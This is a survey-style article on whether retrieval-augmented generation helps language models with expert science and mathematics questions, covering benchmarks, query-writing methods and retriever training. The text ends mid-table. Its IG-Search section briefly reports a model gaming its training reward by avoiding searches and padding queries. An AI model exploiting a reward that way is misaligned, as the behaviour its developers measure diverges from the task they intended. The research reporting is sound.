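# Retrieval-augmented generation for expert problem solving: does searching supply the missing knowledge in scientific questions?

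## Expert questions, missing knowledge and retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the system adds them to a language model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from both. This suits questions whose answer is stated in a single sentence. It is less clearly suited to hard questions in mathematics and the sciences. There the solver often lacks a method, and a search can return many pages on the right subject that don't contain that method.

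### Answering from trained knowledge

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, its parameters, until it predicts a huge body of text well, and much of the text's content ends up in those numbers. Without search, the model can draw only on what they store. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called this store parametric memory. They noted that it is hard to revise or extend, that it gives little insight into where an answer came from, and that the model may produce false statements, or hallucinations.

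A model can also answer wrongly when it has stored the relevant fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the text. To see whether the model could use the fact, they asked four questions about it without that context, two of which went from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them.

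So some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge are failures of recall, and in those cases a search only has to help the model recall a fact it already stores. But the test used Wikipedia facts, which training data very likely covers well. It didn't measure how often models store something like a lemma from a specialist journal, and I wouldn't assume the rate is the same.

### What a reasoning model adds

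A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company first built a version called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning. The model attempted a problem, a program checked the output's format and whether the final answer matched the known one, and training made successful kinds of output more likely. Without being shown human-written solutions, R1-Zero developed habits such as stopping to recheck a step.

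R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer training process for the final model. It was trained first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, then on selected outputs mixed with ordinary text tasks, and finally with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

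Training of this kind mostly improves how a model uses knowledge it already has. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and asked short factual questions that need no derivation. Reasoning helped even on these questions, which they traced to two causes. The smaller cause is the extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one question set was 26.2%, against 20.6% with reasoning off. The larger cause is that the model writes down related facts as it reasons, which makes the wanted fact easier to produce. When those related facts were false, the final answer was more often false too.

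Missing knowledge does more harm in a long scientific problem. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reasoning model used the word "perhaps" more than 30 times per solution on graduate-level science questions. One of the paper's examples asks for the number of carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction. A model that doesn't know the structure of the starting compound, trans-cinnamaldehyde, has to guess it, and each later step depends on that guess.

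### How retrieval works

Lewis and colleagues split all of Wikipedia, as of December 2018, into 21 million passages of 100 words. A program called the retriever ranked the passages by how well they matched the question. The system joined each of the top passages (five or ten during training) to the question separately, and the model generated an answer, giving more weight to passages that the retriever had scored higher. Many later systems paste all the top passages into the input together.

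Everything hangs on the ranking. Older retrievers, of which BM25 is the standard one, count the words that a query and a passage share and give rare words more weight. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained two networks instead, one for questions and one for passages, each of which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. If u is the list for question q and v the list for passage p, the score is

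sim(q, p) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₇₆₈v₇₆₈

A larger sum means a closer match. The passage lists don't depend on the question, so a computer can work out all 21 million in advance and process only the query when it arrives. In the paper's example, the question is who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, and the useful passage contains the word "villain". Word counting misses this match, but the trained score can catch it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the trained score put a passage containing the answer in the top five 65.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for BM25.

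The retriever's score is only as good a guide as its training examples. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their retriever on factual questions paired with passages that contain the answer, so a high score means roughly that a passage resembles those that answered similar questions. A theorem in its general form may look very little like the problem it solves. In *RAISE*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar retriever over Wikipedia for graduate-level science questions and report that plain retrieval can bring up superficially related text instead of the principle the solution needs.

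A second weakness of standard RAG is that it searches only once, using the question as the query, before any reasoning starts. A long solution may need different knowledge at each step. Agentic search lets the model search while it reasons. In Li and colleagues' system, the model writes a query when it lacks knowledge it needs, such as the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde. The program then pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the result, and the model continues reasoning.

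### Three sets of expert questions

Most of the evidence on whether retrieval helps with expert problems comes from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. David Rein, then at New York University, and colleagues released one of them, GPQA, in 2023.

The group M-A-P, with ByteDance Seed and 2077.AI, followed with *SuperGPQA* (2025). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Phan, Gatti and colleagues first described it in a 2025 paper of the same name, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

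| Set | Questions | Format | Who wrote them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 448 | Multiple choice | Experts who held a PhD or were working toward one |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | Multiple choice, 9.67 options on average | Experts picked the source problems, students rewrote them |
| HLE | 2,500 | 24% multiple choice, the rest short exact answers; about 14% include an image | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees |

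GPQA's full title calls it "Google-proof", meaning that a capable outsider with a search engine should still fail to answer its questions. Many studies, including *Search-o1*, use a smaller selection of them called the diamond set.

SuperGPQA gives up some of that care to cover 285 subfields, with at least 50 questions in each. About 42% of the questions need a calculation. The experts preferred worked examples from textbooks, then problems with solutions from websites. Students at Chinese universities turned these into multiple-choice questions and added wrong options, and experts re-solved the suspicious questions with full access to the web. The organisers found that exercise websites often carry wrong answers and that leading models repeated the same errors, and took this as a sign of leaked data. The origin of the questions also matters for tests of search, because the solved original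 may still be online, and a model that finds it can answer without using any theory.

HLE has the strictest rule against lookup. Contributors had to submit "non-searchable" questions, and organisers sent reviewers only those that several leading models failed. About 70,000 attempts yielded 13,000 such questions, which the expert reviewers cut down further. Because the questions were filtered against models, the set leans toward what the models of the time did not know or could not work out. The rule bars questions whose answers a quick search turns up, but the guidelines allow non-trivial syntheses of published information. The theorem needed to solve an HLE question can therefore be in a textbook or paper, where a well-worded search could find it.

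### Four things a solver may lack

A small problem helps show what a search would have to find. Someone tosses a fair coin until three tosses in a row come up heads, tails, heads (HTH). How many tosses does this take on average?

A solver might lack a fact, such as the average waiting time for HTH, which is 10 tosses. Finding it in a table answers the question but teaches the solver nothing about HTHT. A solver might instead lack a definition. The waiting time counts every toss, including the three that make up the pattern, so a solver who counts only the tosses before the pattern begins will answer 7 even if the rest of the work is correct. A solver might also lack a theory or the condition under which it holds, and these take some working out.

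The long route needs no special theory. Write a for the average number of tosses still to come when no part of the pattern is in place, b for the average when the last toss was a useful H, and c for the average after HT. Each toss costs one and leads to one of two situations:

a = 1 + ½b + ½a

b = 1 + ½b + ½c

c = 1 + ½·0 + ½a

In the second equation, another H after an H loses no progress, because the new H can start the pattern. In the third, H completes the pattern and T returns us to the start. The first two equations simplify to a = 2 + b and b = 2 + c, so a = 4 + c. Substituting the third equation gives a = 5 + ½a, so a = 10.

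The short route is a rule associated with the mathematician John Conway. It adds up 2 to the power of each length at which the beginning of the pattern matches its end, counting the whole pattern. For HTH, length 1 counts because the pattern begins and ends with H, length 2 does not because HT differs from TH, and length 3 is the whole pattern, so the answer is 2³ + 2¹ = 10. *The Penney's Game with Group Action* (2020) gives the same rule as twice the "Conway leading number", with 20 for HTHT and 14 for HHH. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (Gao and Bi, 2026) uses the contrast between these two routes to measure how much a stated theory helps a model. Both routes are correct, but longer patterns need more equations, while the rule stays a few lines long.

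*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses gamblers to explain why overlaps matter. Before each toss, a new gambler arrives and bets $1 on H at fair odds. A gambler who wins bets the resulting $2 on T, and one who wins again bets the $4 on H. When HTH first appears, the gambler who arrived before the third-to-last toss has $8, the one who arrived before the last toss has $2, and everyone else has nothing. Because the bets are fair, the average amount paid in must equal the $10 paid out. Gamblers pay in $1 per toss, so HTH takes 10 tosses to appear on average.

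The gamblers also show where the rule stops working. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A fair bet on heads now returns 1/0.6 dollars instead of 2, and the gambler with three wins holds 1/(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 1/0.144. Riis and Paterson (2026), in *Coin flipping and waiting times paradoxes*, state the general theorem: for each overlap, take 1 divided by the probability of that opening stretch of the pattern, and add these up. For HTH this gives

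1/0.144 + 1/0.6 ≈ 6.94 + 1.67 ≈ 8.6

This sum reduces to powers of 2 only when the coin is fair. A solver who uses them for the biased coin gets 10, which looks plausible but is about 16% too high. The fair-coin rule also gives 10 for the mirror pattern THT, whose true average with this coin is about 12.9. The long route adapts easily because the ½s appear explicitly in its equations, so the solver can replace them with 0.6 and 0.4.

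A solver can also have a formula but be unable to use it because a condition is missing. In another of Gao and Bi's tests, a large model had to use solved examples to work out a planted theorem about coloured beads on a ring. Two of its three write-ups gave the correct form for the long-run probabilities but left out the condition that relates the formula's numbers to the rates at which the beads move. A second model given the write-ups scored about zero.

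The four are not equally easy to look up. The name of a compound makes a good query for its structure, and a term makes a good query for its definition. A theory usually has a name that the question doesn't mention, so the solver has to guess what kind of result would help before searching for it. The condition is the easiest to miss, because a page can match the words of the query perfectly without it. The formula in *The Penney's Game with Group Action* is for equally likely letters. For a question about the 0.6 coin, a retriever could reasonably rank that passage near the top because it has coin patterns, expected waits and a worked example. But it would be a distractor, which is a document on the right subject that does not contain what the problem needs.

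## Deciding when to search and writing the queries

Standard RAG runs one search for every question, so it never decides whether to search. An agentic system makes that decision while it reasons, then writes a query for the information it needs. It does both before it retrieves any documents, relying only on its trained knowledge.

### When a search is worth making

The usual rule is that the model searches when it notices a gap in its knowledge. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, instructs the model to reason first and lets it call the search engine if it finds that it lacks some knowledge.

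The rule assumes that a model can detect when it lacks something, which is doubtful. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time. A model this overconfident will probably skip searches it needs. For example, a solver who applies the fair-coin rule to the biased coin sees nothing in the answer that would prompt a search.

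Instead of relying on the model's own sense of a gap, a separate program can try to predict whether retrieval will help. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, had models with 8 and 10 billion parameters answer factual questions with and without five Wikipedia passages. They scored how close each answer came to the known one and took the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, so a positive number means that the passages helped. For the 10-billion model, the number was negative on more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set whose questions combine several facts. The researchers then checked how well different kinds of information predicted it:

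| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual benefit |
| --- | --- |
| The question's words and how common they are in the collection | About 0 to 0.1 |
| How the retriever's scores are spread over the passages | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| The model's internal state after reading the question with and without the passages | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| The question, the passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

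They also measured the model's uncertainty directly at each token, counting it as more uncertain when it spread its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. The drop in peak uncertainty from the answer without passages to the answer with them correlated with the benefit at 0.35–0.55 in most settings, but the correlation was close to zero in a few.

The question alone gives almost no hint of whether a search will help. The useful signals appear only after the search, so it makes more sense to search first and then decide whether to use the results. Dado and colleagues found that using the passages only when their predictor indicated a benefit gave better answers than using them every time. However, their better predictors were trained on 24,000 questions with known answers, and nobody has that many solved research problems in organic chemistry.

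Searching every time is risky because useless results can do harm. Hobor and colleagues ran a small test in which models could make up to five web searches per question. The reported results cover four models and at most 100 questions per model, 25 from each of four datasets. Overall, estimates were worse with search (p = 0.009), and search gave the better estimate on only 39.8% of the matched questions. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this was on only 32 matched questions and could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

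Hobor and colleagues conclude that search disrupts models that already know the subject and modestly helps those with gaps. The first claim looks doubtful. In their main experiment, at the same low reasoning effort and without search, Claude Sonnet's median error was about 80% of the true value, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2, so it is hard to call Sonnet a model with strong knowledge of these statistics. Another possible explanation is that the questions ask for figures that the researchers calculated from raw data and that no published source states directly. A search can therefore return only neighbouring figures, such as the rate for another age group or year. A page with such a figure is a distractor, like the fair-coin formula in a problem about a biased coin.

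Search can also make a model answer when it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improved accuracy on questions that have an answer but made models worse at declining questions that have none. The problem was larger in reasoning models, in deep research systems (agents built for long web investigations), and when search results were noisy. This is a concern for hard scientific problems, which call for this kind of system.

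### Turning a problem into a query

Once the model decides to search, it needs a query. The examples below again use the biased coin, for which the general theorem gives an average wait of about 8.6 tosses for heads, tails, heads (HTH). None of the studies used this problem, so the queries are hand-written in the style of each method.

The simplest query is the question itself, such as "A coin lands heads with probability 0.6. How many tosses does it take on average until heads, tails, heads appears in a row?" Most of these words are about coins and tossing, so a retriever that counts shared words will favour general pages on coin flipping. The page with the relevant theorem uses terms such as "pattern", "overlap" and "waiting time".

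A model can also split the problem into sub-questions and search for each one. For the coin these might be "Which parts of the pattern can already be in place?" and "How many more tosses does it take on average from each of them?" Searching for the second would probably return pages on Markov chains, processes where the next step depends only on the current situation. Those pages explain the longer solution, with one equation per situation, but don't lead to the theorem that gives a shorter one, because the model wrote the sub-questions from the plan it already had. Such a search can supply a missing part of the plan but is unlikely to find a different plan.

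Step-back prompting goes the other way, from the specific question to the general principle behind it. *Take a Step Back* (2023) introduced the method, in which the model works out the principle before it answers. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes its use in search. Given a question about one chemical reaction, the model first retrieves the general principles that govern such reactions and then applies them. For the coin, the query might be "What determines the average number of independent trials until an event first occurs?"

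The search would likely return a page on the geometric distribution, where the average wait for an event with probability p is 1/p. With p = 0.144, the chance of getting HTH in three tosses, this gives about 6.9 tosses, which is too low because it ignores that HTH can overlap with itself. The query was too general because it described waiting for any event, while the theorem is about waiting for a pattern. Choosing the right level of generality takes some knowledge of which theories exist.

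### A made-up answer as the query

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, started from the fact that a question and a document that answers it are different kinds of text, which makes them hard to compare. Their method, called HyDE (for Hypothetical Document Embeddings), compares documents with documents. It tells a language model to write a paragraph that answers the question, even if the details turn out to be false. A network f then turns each made-up paragraph d into a list of numbers. With N paragraphs and the question q, the search uses the average

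v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

and ranks real documents by how closely their own lists match v. The network needs no training on pairs of questions and answers, because it only has to recognise similar documents.

For the coin, a made-up paragraph might read: "The expected waiting time depends on how the pattern overlaps itself. HTH begins and ends with H, so the expected number of tosses is 2³ + 2¹ = 10." The answer is wrong for this coin, but the paragraph uses the same words as the right page. Gao and colleagues expect the network to compress the text so heavily that false details drop out.

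HyDE improved ordinary searches, as measured by a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. On two sets of web queries, it raised the score from 44.5 to 61.3 and from 42.1 to 57.9, compared with giving the same network the plain question. On a collection about COVID-19, the score rose from 27.3 to 59.3, although BM25, a retriever that counts words, already scored 59.5 there.

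Expert problems add a difficulty that those tests don't cover. Compression that removes the false "10" may also remove the 0.6, and with it the fact that the coin is biased. A page on fair coins would then match about as well as the general theorem.

### RAISE

Oh and colleagues designed RAISE for scientific questions. It combines splitting a problem with rewriting the query, in these steps:

1. The model splits the problem into sub-questions and writes a first search query for each.
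2. It combines each sub-question with its first query into a new "logical query", which is meant to express the reasoning that the sub-question needs.
3. The retriever fetches the ten best passages for the logical query, and the program discards any whose match score is below a fixed threshold.
4. The model answers the sub-question from the remaining passages, the original problem and its answers so far.
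5. After the last sub-question, it combines the partial answers into a final one.

For the coin, the sub-question could be how many more tosses it takes after HT, and the first query could be "expected waiting time coin pattern". The logical query might be: "The expected waiting time from a partial pattern is one plus the average expected waiting time from the situations the next toss can lead to." It leaves out the numbers and states a principle roughly as a textbook would.

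Oh and colleagues compared queries from three methods on the same sub-questions. Step-back queries were broad definitions, and HyDE's paragraphs contained invented values for the quantities in the problem. RAISE's queries gave the general formula. Including the formula probably helps the retriever, but it also means the model had written it down before searching for it.

Oh and colleagues ran their main tests with Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) on the 198 questions of GPQA's diamond set. For SuperGPQA and for MMLU, an older family of exam questions, they used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). The search collection was always Wikipedia as of December 2018. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All methods reason step by step, and those from the sub-questions row down also split the problem.

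| Method | GPQA | SuperGPQA science, hard | SuperGPQA science, middle | SuperGPQA engineering, hard | MMLU-Pro chemistry | MMLU-Pro biology | MMLU college chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 42.4 | 4.5 | 15.1 | 6.5 | 25.4 | 51.9 | 49.5 |
| Standard RAG | 46.0 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 25.2 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| Sub-questions, no search | 44.9 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.1 | 24.6 | 54.0 | 45.4 |
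| Step-back, no search | 44.4 | 5.0 | 15.1 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 56.5 | 43.0 |
| Sub-questions as queries | 46.0 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 |
| Step-back queries | 43.4 | 5.5 | 15.6 | 9.0 | 23.1 | 56.3 | 43.0 |
| HyDE | 46.5 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 7.0 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 49.0 |
| RAISE | 51.0 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 59.3 | 51.0 |

RAISE has the highest score in every column. The GPQA percentages correspond to 84 correct answers out of 198 without search, 91 with standard RAG, 92 with HyDE and 101 with RAISE. RAISE's lead of nine questions over HyDE could partly be luck, but luck is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern because the same order holds across seven sets.

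The other methods are much less consistent. Standard RAG answered seven more GPQA questions correctly, but it lowered accuracy on college chemistry from 49.5% to 43.0%, and HyDE only brought that back to 49.0%. When a model already gets about half the questions right, giving it a page on the same subject can easily lower its score.

The SuperGPQA results are somewhat suspect. The questions have almost ten options on average, so guessing should get about 10% right. On the two hard subsets, RAISE scores 10.1% and 10.6%, and most other methods do worse than guessing. Oh and colleagues report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on the hard science subset, which is a rise from 15 to 20 correct answers out of 199. Their average improvement of 13% is also relative and includes both hard subsets. The middle-difficulty science result, 39 correct answers against 30 without search, is more informative.

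Part of RAISE's advantage comes from splitting the problem, which helps some models even without documents. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini got 81 questions right with plain step-by-step reasoning, 90 after splitting the problem, and 95 with RAISE, so splitting accounts for nine of the 14 extra answers. With standard RAG or HyDE, the same model scored slightly lower than it did without search. For Mistral, splitting added five correct answers and RAISE another 12, so search seems to have mattered more.

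To check whether RAISE found better passages, Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate how much each passage helped the reasoning. RAISE had the smallest share of passages that were irrelevant or only on the same subject as the question. Annotators with chemistry training, who didn't know which method had found which passage, ranked the methods in the same order on a sample of 20. This is useful evidence about query writing, but the models tested are small by current standards. A stronger model would already know more of the principles that Wikipedia explains, and Wikipedia is a poor source for a lemma from a specialist journal.

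### Learning to search from the final answer

The methods so far rely on instructions that people wrote, but researchers can also train a model to write better queries. One way is to show it examples of good searches, though *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good examples are hard to produce in large numbers. Another way is reinforcement learning, which needs only questions with known answers.

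In Jin and colleagues' system, the model searches as it reasons, up to a limit on the number of steps. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The training calculation skips the search results in the text because the model didn't write them. On seven sets of factual questions, Jin and colleagues report relative accuracy gains over RAG baselines of 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion.

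*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a model partial credit when its answer overlapped with the correct one, and a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Training used only MuSiQue, whose questions each need several searches. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 22.3% of MuSiQue's test questions exactly right, compared with 8.7% for the best untrained search method and 3.8% without search. It also improved on three other question sets it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something about searching in general.

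A reward for the final answer says little about individual queries, though. A common training method has the model try each question several times and gives each attempt the score

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of five attempts are right. The right ones score about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. A precise query and a vague one therefore get equal credit if both attempts end in the right answer. If all five attempts fail, which will happen often on very hard questions, every score is zero and the model learns almost nothing.

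### Rewarding each search

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, give each search its own reward. It measures how much the results raised the model's probability of writing the correct answer, compared with results taken from random other questions:

IG = log P(answer | real results) − average of log P(answer | random results)

One example from Liang and colleagues asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The query found a passage that names both Wilhelm Wundt and his father, Maximilian. The two terms were −1.82 and −3.54, so the reward was +1.72, meaning the passage made each token of the answer about 5.6 times as likely. Another example asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The query was good, but the model already knew the answer, 1889, and the passage also mentioned 1887. The terms were −0.42 and −0.18, so the reward was −0.24. To avoid penalizing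 such queries, they set every reward between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero.

The model exploited earlier versions of the reward. When bad searches carried their full penalty, it learned to avoid searching, and average accuracy fell to 39.1%, compared with 40.3% for a version that didn't reward individual searches. Liang and colleagues reduced the penalties to a tenth. When every token of a query earned the full reward, the model wrote needlessly long queries, so they divided the reward by the query's length. With both corrections, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% on seven sets of factual questions, against 41.4% for the strongest method that rewards only whole attempts.

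The gain in accuracy is small, but the change in searching behaviour is larger. The trained model averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on questions that need several, while a comparable model without the extra reward averaged 2.0 and 2.3. So training can improve how a model decides whether to search again, as well as how it words the query.

This reward would probably work less well for theories. It is based on the probability of the answer right after the search results and a short summary of them, which leaves little room for reasoning. For the biased coin, a page containing "8.6" would earn a large reward, but a page with the general theorem would barely make "8.6" more likely, because the model would still have to do the calculation. Liang and colleagues tested only factual questions, where this problem hardly arises.

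### Training on scientific questions

Models trained on trivia learn to find people, places and dates. In *SciResearcher*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this prepares them poorly for science, where knowledge is scattered across papers and often has to be used in calculations. They built a program that writes training questions from academic papers in biology and chemistry.

For conceptual questions, an agent starts from a specialised term, reads papers about it and writes a multiple-choice question. A second agent replaces a key term in the question with a clue that takes another search to work out, and the system can repeat this step several times. For computational questions, the agent looks for a scientific model with equations that language models are unlikely to know, and writes a realistic problem that needs it. Language models then write five programs to solve the problem.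 The system drops the question as too easy if all five agree, and also drops it if all five fail or all give different answers. Otherwise it treats the majority answer as correct, subject to a further check.

The last step is the most relevant here. The system hides some of the equations from the computational questions, so the solver has to find the source and therefore trains on finding a theory. But the system also adds search hints to the question, which supply part of what the solver would otherwise have to work out alone.

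The training set had only 371 conceptual questions, 104 computational ones and 252 from two existing datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model learned first from solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam with expert-verified answers. Before training, the model got 12 right in the same agent system. It got 19 right after learning from the solutions and 29 (19.5%) after reinforcement learning. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on factual questions, got 12.

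This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show that the queries improved. The trained model also worked for longer and used its tools more often, and the main comparison doesn't include the trained model with search switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, got 28 of the 149 questions right without search. On 92 hard biology questions from SuperGPQA, it scored 65% and the small model scored 36%. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test mathematics or physics, where the missing knowledge is more often a theorem.

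### Asking for a theory you don't know

All of these methods are limited because the best query names the theory, and a solver who can name it already knows much of what the search was supposed to supply. The query "Conway leading numbers waiting time biased coin" would lead almost directly to the right pages, but someone who has never heard of Conway's rule can't write it.

Gao and Bi have some direct evidence on this. They described the coin-pattern process to Qwen3-32B before showing it any problems. Some prompts asked whether it knew a published result, and others asked it to guess the form of the answer. None of its eight answers named Conway. A 235-billion-parameter model, given a slightly different prompt, named Conway in two of four answers. The sample is tiny, but it fits the worry that the models that most need a theory are the least able to search for it by name.

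Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, looked for the same problem in HyDE. They had seven language models write made-up documents for three sets of fact-checking claims, then tested whether each document already contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. With GPT-4o mini on the FEVER set, searching with the plain claim retrieved 26.8% of the needed evidence in the top five results. HyDE retrieved 40.0% for claims whose made-up document contained such a sentence, but only 23.4% for the rest. The pattern was similar for the other models and sets, with a few exceptions.

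So HyDE may often work because the model already knows the answer. But the 26.8% covers all claims, and the claims that a model knows nothing about are probably harder to search for by any method. The figures therefore show that HyDE's average gain came from the other claims, but not that it did worse than the plain query on the claims the model knew nothing about.

Gao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On the first set of web queries, the score was 44.5 without HyDE. With HyDE, it rose to 48.9 when a model with 11 billion parameters wrote the paragraphs, 53.8 with 52 billion and 61.3 with 175 billion. Larger models know more, though Gao and colleagues note that differences in training may also have contributed.

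Still, a query that contains errors can work, because it only has to be closer to the right passage than to the others. The made-up coin paragraph gave a wrong answer but still mentioned overlaps and waiting times. Oh and colleagues make the same claim for RAISE, whose queries tend to find useful passages even when the queries contain factual errors. This seems right when the model gets a detail wrong but uses the right kind of theory.

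The case for building queries from a model's guesses is much weaker when the model has the wrong kind of theory in mind. Gao and Bi's theorem about beads on a ring is unpublished, so no search could have found it, but the models' guesses show what they would have searched for. All 16 answers reasoned from detailed balance, a condition under which every move happens as often as its reverse in the long run. The process doesn't satisfy that condition, so a query based on these guesses would have found many pages about the wrong property, and the agreement among those pages might have made the model more confident.

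Describing the problem in a search query is safer than guessing the theory, because a description doesn't commit the search to an answer. For example, "average number of tosses until a given sequence appears, unequal probabilities, sequence overlaps itself" lists what the theorem must cover without naming it. The solver still has to notice that the overlap matters, which takes some insight but is easier than knowing Conway's rule.

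Making several searches reduces the burden further, because the model then only has to recognise a useful term when it sees one. The first query can be plain, such as "expected waiting time for a coin pattern". If a result mentions Conway or a martingale, the mathematical name for the fair-betting argument with the gamblers, the model can use that word in its next query. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) builds on a similar idea. A language model judges the search results, and that feedback helps avoid the problems with made-up documents. But the first search still has to bring back a page that contains a useful term, which depends on the retriever as much as on the query.

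## Finding the passage that holds the theory

Once the model has written a query, a retriever picks a few documents out of thousands or millions. It usually ranks them by shared words or similar meaning. Both measures favour documents on the same subject as the query, but the needed theory may be in a document about something else.

### Why the subject wins

BM25 gives rare words more weight. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give the usual weight for a word that appears in n of a collection's N documents:

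log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 1,000 of them gets a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in 300,000 gets about 0.8. In the question about the biased coin, the rare words are probably "coin", "heads" and "tails". A proof of the general theorem written for random strings of letters would solve the problem but get no score from those words.

A trained retriever can match "bad guy" with "villain" because they mean the same thing, but a problem about coin flips and a theorem about strings of letters don't. The theorem applies to the problem because heads and tails can be treated as letters, and seeing that takes a step of reasoning.

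In physics, different research communities describe the same thing in different terms. *StringQFT* (Yu, 2026) presents a set of textbooks on deriving quantum field theories, which describe particles, from string theory. In this field, the same question can be stated in terms of strings, geometry or extended objects called branes. Yu warns that two names for one object may share no words, and that a passage with the right words may rest on different physical assumptions.

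### BRIGHT

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues) presents a benchmark for searches of this kind, with 1,385 questions in 12 sets. Seven sets come from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), annotators followed the links in accepted or well-rated answers, kept the pages that the answers depended on, and split them into passages, which count as the right results. They then used Google to find and add pages on the same subject that didn't provide what the question needed, so the collection deliberately contains many distractors.

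In two more sets, the retrieval target is programming documentation or a similar solved problem. In the last three, the query is a mathematical problem, and the target is either the theorem needed to solve it or other solved problems that use the same theorem.

BRIGHT scores rankings with nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. *DecisionRank* (2026) writes out the formula, which in simpler notation is

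nDCG@10 = [g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + g₁₀/log₂(11)] / (the same sum for the best possible ranking)

Here g₁ is the gain of the top result, which is zero for an irrelevant document and positive for a relevant one. Suppose a question has two relevant passages with a gain of 1 each, and the retriever puts them at ranks 3 and 12. The numerator is 1/log₂(4) = 0.5, because the passage at rank 12 is too low to count. The best ranking would give 1 + 1/log₂(3) ≈ 1.63. The score is 0.5/1.63 ≈ 0.31, or 31 on the 0–100 scale that most papers use. If the first passage moved up to rank 1, the score would rise to 61.

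In July 2024, the best retriever on the BRIGHT leaderboard scored 22.5 with the questions as written, and BM25 scored 14.5. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which had led a general retrieval benchmark with 59.0, scored 18.3. Replacing the question with GPT-4's reasoning about it raised BM25 to 27.0, the highest score that month. This fits the pattern in query writing, where the model supplies vocabulary the question lacks. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reran eight of the original retrievers and reproduced their averages to within rounding.

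Scores have risen since then, mainly because researchers began training retrievers for this task. They typically have a language model write hard questions for existing documents, then pair each question with a useful passage and with plausible passages that don't help. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested two such retrievers, Diver-Retriever-4B and Reason-Embed-4B, alongside BM25 and an ordinary trained retriever, BGE-large:

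| Retriever | Stack Exchange (7 sets) | Coding (2 sets) | Competition mathematics | Find a question using the same theorem | Find the theorem | All 12 sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
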